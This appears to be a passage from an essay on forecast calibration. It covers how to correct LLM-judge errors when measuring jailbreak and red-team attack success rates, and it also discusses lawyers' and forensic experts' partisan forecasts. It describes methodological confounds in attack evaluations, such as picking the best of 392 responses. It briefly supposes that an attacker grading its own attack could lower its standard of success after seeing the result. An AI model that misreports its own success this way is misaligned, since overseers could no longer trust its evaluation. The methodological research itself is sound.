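If a judge counts 30% of failed attacks and 90% of successful ones as successes, its errors cancel out when 75% of attacks actually succeed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, find the same crossing point in an example with these error rates. Scored by this judge, a calibrated attacker would look underconfident about attacks it rated below 75% and overconfident about those it rated above.

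The judge's errors do not affect the gap between roles, but they can mislead testers about which role is right. If an attacker estimates the success rate at 36% and a defender estimates it at 10%, testers who rely on this judge will blame the defender for the whole gap, even though the defender's estimate was correct.

A second judge can help if it makes different mistakes. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe the gain in terms of odds. In the example, the odds that an attack succeeded start at 1 to 9. The judge is three times as likely to flag a successful attack as a failed one, so one flag raises the odds to 3 to 9, a 25% chance. A flag from an independent second judge with the same error rates would raise them to 9 to 9, or 50%. If the second judge always makes the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 25%.

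The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* made many of the same mistakes. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on outputs that all the other judges had misjudged. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

### Correcting the reported rate

If testers know a judge's error rates, they can work backwards from the reported success rate to the true one. In the example, if a is the true rate, then

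0.36 = 0.90a + 0.30(1 − a)

and therefore

a = (0.36 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.10

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes the judge does better than guessing, meaning the judge is more likely to flag a success than a failure.

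The correction recovers the overall success rate but does not identify which 90 of the 360 reported successes are real. The overall rate is enough to measure an attacker's overconfidence, which depends only on the mean forecast and the true rate. A Brier score or AUROC needs correct verdicts on individual attacks, which the correction cannot provide.

Testers also need to estimate the judge's error rates, which they do by having people label some of the attacks. Suppose they label 100 successes and 100 failures and find the error rates in the example. Even if the model judges an unlimited number of other attacks, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0% to 22% for the true success rate. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the judge's error rate on failed attacks, so the testers should have labeled more failures and fewer successes. Lee and colleagues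 propose using a small pilot to choose the mix.

The correction helps less when the judge is less accurate, because a smaller divisor magnifies errors in the reported rate more. Dividing by 0.60 multiplies an error by about 1.7. For a judge that is right 55% of the time on an even mix of successes and failures, the divisor is only 0.10, so an error of 3 points becomes 30.

The correction also fails when a judge never reports a success, because it then divides zero by zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined a judge of AI agents that handle transactions, concludes that a reported rate near zero gives no information about the true rate unless people check some cases independently.

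Checking outcomes automatically where possible reduces reliance on the judge. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, uses a judge only for cases that automatic checks can't settle. Suppose automatic checks confirm violations in 20% of runs, and the judge from the example flags 36% of the rest. The uncorrected total is 20% + 0.8 × 36%, or about 49%. Correcting for the judge's errors lowers the 36% to 10%, which makes the total 20% + 0.8 × 10%, or 28%. *ScopeBench* treats its corrected figures as a check on the main results, since the judge's error rates are themselves estimates.

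### When the judge's errors differ between systems

The correction can make a comparison worse if the judge's error rates differ between the two systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both succeed half the time. The judge correctly classifies 80% of the outputs from each system, but it reports success rates of 60% and 46%.

The difference comes from the kinds of mistakes the judge makes. Those figures imply that the judge flags 90% of successes and 30% of failures for the first system, as in the earlier example, and 76% of successes and 16% of failures for the second. Using the right error rates for each system gives the true rate of 50% for both. But if testers measure the error rates on the first system and apply them to both, they get 50% for the first and (0.46 − 0.30)/0.60, or about 27%, for the second, which increases the false difference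 from 14 points to 23.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case with real models, though on biology questions instead of attacks. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another, but a judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points, so anyone relying on that result would have been confident that the less accurate model was better.

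Estimating the error rates separately for each model avoided the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The judge could barely tell the better model's right answers from its wrong ones, so its verdicts gave the correction little information to use. Another method, which relies more on human labels when the judge is poor, got the direction right but put that model 14.9 points ahead.

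Differences in the judge's error rate could also distort a comparison of roles. If an attacker expects the same success rate against two systems, but the judge falsely reports more successes on one, the attacker will seem to have underestimated that system's weakness. The same can happen within one system if the attacks the attacker finds most promising are also the most likely to fool the judge.

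### When attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the measurements must be valid, which requires suitable requests and a judge whose errors do not favor one side.

The first condition often fails because testers allow different numbers of attempts. In one published comparison, a new attack method succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%. But the testers collected 392 responses to each request for the new method and picked the most promising, while they collected only one for the older method. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

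Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model. They collected 50 responses to each, at a setting that makes responses more varied, and found a success rate of 83%. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with one response each, and 88% for the best of its 17 attack methods. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of that method's apparent advantage may have come from making more attempts.

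The requests can also be unsuitable. The same 160 requests were supposed to violate AI companies' policies. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate it in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate on such requests does not show that a model is unsafe.

Testers also have to decide how to count responses that the judge cannot evaluate. Noumi and colleagues warn against recording these as failed attacks, because they are often the most evasive and severe. If a judge finds 20 successes in 100 attacks and cannot score ten of the rest, the success rate by its own standard could be anywhere from 20% to 30%. Two testers who treat those ten differently could report different rates for identical results.

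Forecasts must also refer to the same number of attempts to be comparable. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who forecasts a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts and a defender who forecasts a 1% chance for a single attempt are both right.

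## Forecasts by working lawyers and other advocates

Researchers have asked lawyers for the probability that they would succeed in a real case and later checked the outcome, a comparison missing from the red-teaming records. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) collected such forecasts from 481 American lawyers. On average, the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of reaching their goal, and they reached it in 57% of cases.

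### What the lawyers predicted

The researchers recruited lawyers by telephone and at professional training seminars. Each lawyer picked a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months, stated the minimum outcome that would count as a win, and gave the probability of getting at least that. After the case ended, the researchers called back and compared the result with the stated minimum.

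Overconfidence averaged about 7.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 12 points). This average combines errors in opposite directions. Figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the paper's significance tests, assuming the forecasts in each band averaged close to its midpoint.

| Stated chance of success | Lawyers | Mean forecast | Share who reached their goal |
|---|---|---|---|
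| 0–45% | 65 | 27% | 48% |
| 46–55% | 97 | about 50% | about 50% |
| 56–65% | 65 | about 60% | about 53% |
| 66–75% | 119 | about 71% | about 60% |
| 76–85% | 80 | about 80% | about 56% |
| 86–100% | 55 | about 93% | 70% |

Lawyers who expected to fail succeeded almost half the time. Those who were nearly certain of success achieved it only 70% of the time, according to a press release from UC Irvine. From the lowest band of forecasts to the highest, the forecasts rose by about 66 percentage points but the success rate rose by only 22. The forecasts were therefore somewhat informative but far too extreme. Their Brier score was about 0.27, worse than the 0.25 that the lawyers would have scored by always saying 50%.

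Random errors could produce this pattern even if the forecasters had not taken a side. Extreme forecasts include many of the largest errors, so very low forecasts tend to be too low and very high ones too high. Favoring one's own side would instead raise the forecasts as a whole, so the evidence for that bias is the 7.5-point average rather than the much larger errors at the top of the scale.

### Whether the side mattered

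Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also reported forecasts and outcomes by role. The confidence intervals below are approximate because they use the spread of forecasts among all civil or all criminal lawyers rather than the spread within each role.

| Lawyer for | Lawyers | Mean forecast | Success rate | Overconfidence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 182 | 65.1% | 51.6% | 13.5 points | 6 to 21 |
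| Civil defendant | 155 | 65.1% | 62.6% | 2.5 points | −6 to 11 |
| Prosecution | 79 | 72.8% | 67.1% | 5.7 points | −6 to 17 |
| Criminal defendant | 65 | 50.1% | 43.7% | 6.4 points | −7 to 20 |

Only the plaintiffs' lawyers were overconfident by more than chance could easily explain. Each of the other three groups could have been well calibrated.

In civil cases, the side bringing the claim was 11 points more overconfident than the side defending against it, but the interval for that difference runs from about 0 to 22 points. In criminal cases, the two sides were less than a point apart, with a margin of error of about 18 points. The study is therefore only weak evidence that attackers are more overconfident than defenders.

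The two civil groups also had the same mean forecast, so the difference between them came entirely from how often they succeeded. Criminal lawyers seem to have known which side usually does better. Defenders put their chance of success 23 points lower than prosecutors did, and succeeded 23 points less often.

The complement test does not work here. The civil lawyers' mean forecasts add up to 130%, but their success rates also exceed 100%, adding up to 114%, because the two groups were working on different cases and their goals were not exact opposites. Even in a single case, both sides can reach their goals. For example, a $60,000 settlement satisfies both a plaintiff who wants at least $50,000 and a defendant who is willing to pay up to $80,000.

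### What the lawyers chose for themselves

Nobody assigned these lawyers to their sides, cases or goals, and any of those choices could have affected their apparent overconfidence.

A lawyer who takes only the cases that look strongest will overrate them on average, just as an attacker overrates the plan it picks. Plaintiffs' lawyers often earn a fee only if they win, so they have a reason to be selective. This selection could explain why they were more overconfident than the lawyers defending civil cases, even if neither group favored its own side.

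Two lawyers who give themselves the same chance of success may also have set very different goals, and the one with the more ambitious goal will fail more often. The table would show the same result if plaintiffs' lawyers tended to set ambitious goals without lowering their forecasts enough.

The outcomes also depended on what the lawyers and their clients decided later. About 59% of the cases ended in a settlement, and 31% went to trial. A lawyer who settled for less than the original goal counted as failing, although the settlement may have been wise and the lawyer might have won in court. The study also covered only cases that the lawyers expected to go to trial. Disputes in which both sides were realistic may have settled earlier, leaving a more overconfident group.

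The researchers also lost 44% of the 859 lawyers who completed the first interview, mostly because courts postponed their trials until after the study ended. If the missing lawyers made similar forecasts, they would have had to succeed about 74% of the time for the overall overconfidence to disappear. The other lawyers succeeded only 57% of the time, but postponed cases may differ from those that finish on time.

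No neutral lawyers made forecasts for the same cases, so the study cannot separate the effect of having a side from general overconfidence. People are often overconfident even when they have no client to represent. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analyzed more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partner countries. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, despite strong incentives to be accurate.

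One of these officials' errors could distort a comparison between red and blue teams, although the officials were not acting as either. They were especially prone to false positives, too often thinking something was true when it was not. If attackers and defenders had the same tendency, and testers asked both whether an attack would succeed, both would overestimate the chance. The attackers would look overconfident and the defenders underconfident, even if neither favored its own side.

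### When the lawyers judged their own success

In the follow-up interviews, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also asked the lawyers whether they had achieved their minimum goal, without reminding them what it had been. About 66% said yes, but when the researchers compared the outcomes with the recorded goals, they found that 57% had.

| Lawyer for | Mean forecast | Success rate against the recorded goal | Success rate by the lawyer's own account |
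|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 65.1% | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| Civil defendant | 65.1% | 62.6% | 70.3% |
| Prosecution | 72.8% | 67.1% | 77.2% |
| Criminal defendant | 50.1% | 43.7% | 60.1% |

Judged by their own accounts, the lawyers as a group would look slightly underconfident. Criminal defenders shift the most, from 6 points overconfident to 10 points underconfident.

The lawyers may have forgotten their goals or changed their minds about what was achievable as the case developed. Two thirds of those who missed their goal said they were somewhat or very pleased with the result. Even the comparison with the recorded goal was not fully independent, because the lawyers themselves described how their cases had ended.

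An attacker that judges its own attack in a safety test could also lower its standard for success after seeing the result, which would make its forecast look more accurate than it was. Testers can prevent this by writing down what counts as success before the attack begins and having someone else, or an automatic check, apply that definition.

### Whether experience helps

More years of practice did not improve the lawyers' calibration. Those with up to ten years of experience gave themselves a 65% chance on average and succeeded in 57% of cases, while those with more than ten years gave 63% and succeeded in 55%.

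Experienced lawyers may take on harder cases, which could hide an improvement in their forecasts. Years of practice are also a crude measure of experience with a particular kind of case. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues describe Marijke Malsch's Dutch study of criminal lawyers, in which specialists were better calibrated than general practitioners.

UC Irvine's press release also presents women as better than men at predicting outcomes. The two groups made almost identical forecasts (65% for women and 64% for men), but women reached their goals 64% of the time and men 55%. The study included only 99 women, so the difference in success rates could be due to chance.

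College debaters' predictions did become more accurate with experience, though even experienced debaters were overconfident. *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* (Meer and Van Wesep, 2007) found this by comparing American debaters' predictions with the results of their rounds. Debaters find out soon after each round whether they won, while a lawyer may wait months for a result that is neither a clear win nor a clear loss.

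This is possible because a forecaster can get better at telling likely wins from likely losses while still overrating her chances in both. Suppose a novice gives herself a 65% chance before every round and wins half of them. A more experienced debater gives herself 85% before rounds in which her true chance is 70%, and 45% before rounds in which it is 30%. If she has equal numbers of both, she also wins half her rounds and is overconfident by 15 points on average. But her Brier score is better (0.23, compared with 0.27 for the novice), and subtracting 15 points from each forecast would make her perfectly calibrated.

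Meer and Van Wesep tested a theory by the economists Olivier Compte and Andrew Postlewaite, who argued that some overconfidence can last because confidence improves performance. The debaters' results fit the theory but do not prove that overconfidence was useful, because debaters could have learned which rounds were difficult and stayed optimistic for some other reason. Since every round has a loser, greater confidence on both sides cannot raise the average chance of winning.

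### Listing reasons for failure

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also tested a way to reduce overconfidence. They asked some lawyers, chosen at random, to list reasons why they might not reach their goal before estimating the probability that they would. The mean forecast was 64.3% both for these lawyers and for the others. The two groups, of 212 and 269 lawyers, were large enough to rule out a reduction of more than about 4 percentage points, so the exercise is unlikely to have removed most of the overconfidence.

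A similar exercise had worked for the students in the motorcycle case, although their instructions also included a hint about which way to adjust. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that lawyers resist the exercise more because they are more invested in real cases.

The reasons the lawyers gave may also be part of the explanation. Most concerned the facts of the case, the judge or jury, the witnesses or the client. Only about 3% concerned the skill, preparation or experience of the lawyers on either side. Lawyers probably already knew the weaknesses in their evidence and had taken them into account, in which case writing them down would add nothing. Eighteen lawyers who received the instruction gave no reasons.

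### Opposing experts who assess the same person

Expert witnesses, unlike lawyers, are supposed to be impartial. In some American court cases, two experts assess the same person for opposing sides, so researchers can compare their scores. Many of these cases concern sex offenders whom a state wants to keep confined after their prison sentences because it considers them likely to reoffend.

*Rater (dis)agreement on risk assessment measures in sexually violent predator proceedings* (Meeks, Turner and colleagues, 2009) reviewed cases in which opposing experts had scored the same offender. It measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two raters always give the same score and close to 0 when their scores agree no better than chance. *Reliability of risk assessment measures used in sexually violent predator proceedings* (Miller, Kimonis and colleagues, 2012) measured agreement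 between evaluators without focusing on opposing pairs.

| Assessment tool | Agreement between opposing experts | Agreement between evaluators in general |
|---|---|---|
| Static-99 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Minnesota Sex Offender Screening Tool (revised) | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Psychopathy Checklist (revised) | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Opposing experts agreed less on all three tools. The two studies covered different offenders and evaluators, so being on opposite sides may not explain the whole difference. But Meeks and colleagues also found that opposing experts' scores often differed in the direction that helped the side paying them. The Static-99, which leaves less to the evaluator's judgment than the Psychopathy Checklist, seemed least affected.

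Prosecution experts gave average scores of around 24 on the Psychopathy Checklist, while defense experts gave the same people around 18, according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges*. The scale runs from 0 to 40, and 30 is the conventional threshold for psychopathy.

Lawyers could produce a gap of that size just by choosing whom to hire. Palo Alto University also describes an analysis of 558 Texas offenders in which differences between evaluators accounted for about 32% of the variance in checklist scores. If the scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, the evaluators' average scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If prosecutors then hired only from the stricter half of evaluators and defense lawyers only from the more lenient half, their experts would be about 7 points apart on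 average, even if no expert adjusted a score to help a client.

Neal points out that researchers cannot use court records to separate this kind of selection from a change in the expert's judgment. Lawyers may also hire several experts and call only those whose findings help. The randomized experiment with forensic experts showed that believing they worked for one side was enough to change their scores, so both selection and changed judgment probably contribute to the gap in real cases.

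### Whether the neutral score falls in between

Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012), in *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*, tested whether the truth lies somewhere between two opposing experts. Two independent raters rescored 88 offenders from their files. Both the state and the defense had reported a score on the Psychopathy Checklist in half of these cases, and only the state had in the other half.

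The independent raters agreed closely with each other, with an intraclass correlation of 0.95. In the cases with two opposing scores, they agreed poorly with both the state's experts (0.29) and the defense's (0.14). The raters also gave higher scores than the experts did, so averaging the two sides' scores would not have reproduced theirs.

When only the state's expert had reported a score, agreement with the independent raters was much better (0.63). Rufino and colleagues suggest that the defense may have sought its own score for offenders who were harder to assess. So part of the disagreement between opposing experts could come from the difficulty of the cases rather than from the side each expert worked for.

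The independent raters may have been wrong too. They worked only from files, while the experts could also draw on interviews, and two raters can agree because they have the same limited information. Palo Alto University describes another study in which clinicians who interviewed offenders gave more variable scores than graduate students who only read the files, but the clinicians' scores predicted later violence better.

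### From a score to a probability

Like a monitor's ratings, these scores can be converted into probabilities only by using the rates observed in a comparison group. If 10% of people with a certain score reoffended in one group and 20% did in another, two experts could agree on the score but give the court very different estimates by using different groups.

Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 experts about how they report results from a revised version of the Static-99. Reporting practices differed with the side the experts usually worked for. A structured tool can therefore reduce disagreement about the score while leaving experts free to favor a side when they explain what it means. The survey cannot show whether working for one side changed the experts' practices, because experts may prefer to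 work for the side that already suits their approach.

The experts may not notice their own bias. In another survey, *Psychopathy Checklist-Revised Use and Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Evaluations*, evaluators tended to accept that others might be biased but not that they themselves might be. Palo Alto University recommends that evaluators record their scores and compare the averages for each side that hired them. That comparison could mislead an evaluator whose prosecution and defense cases involve different kinds of offenders.
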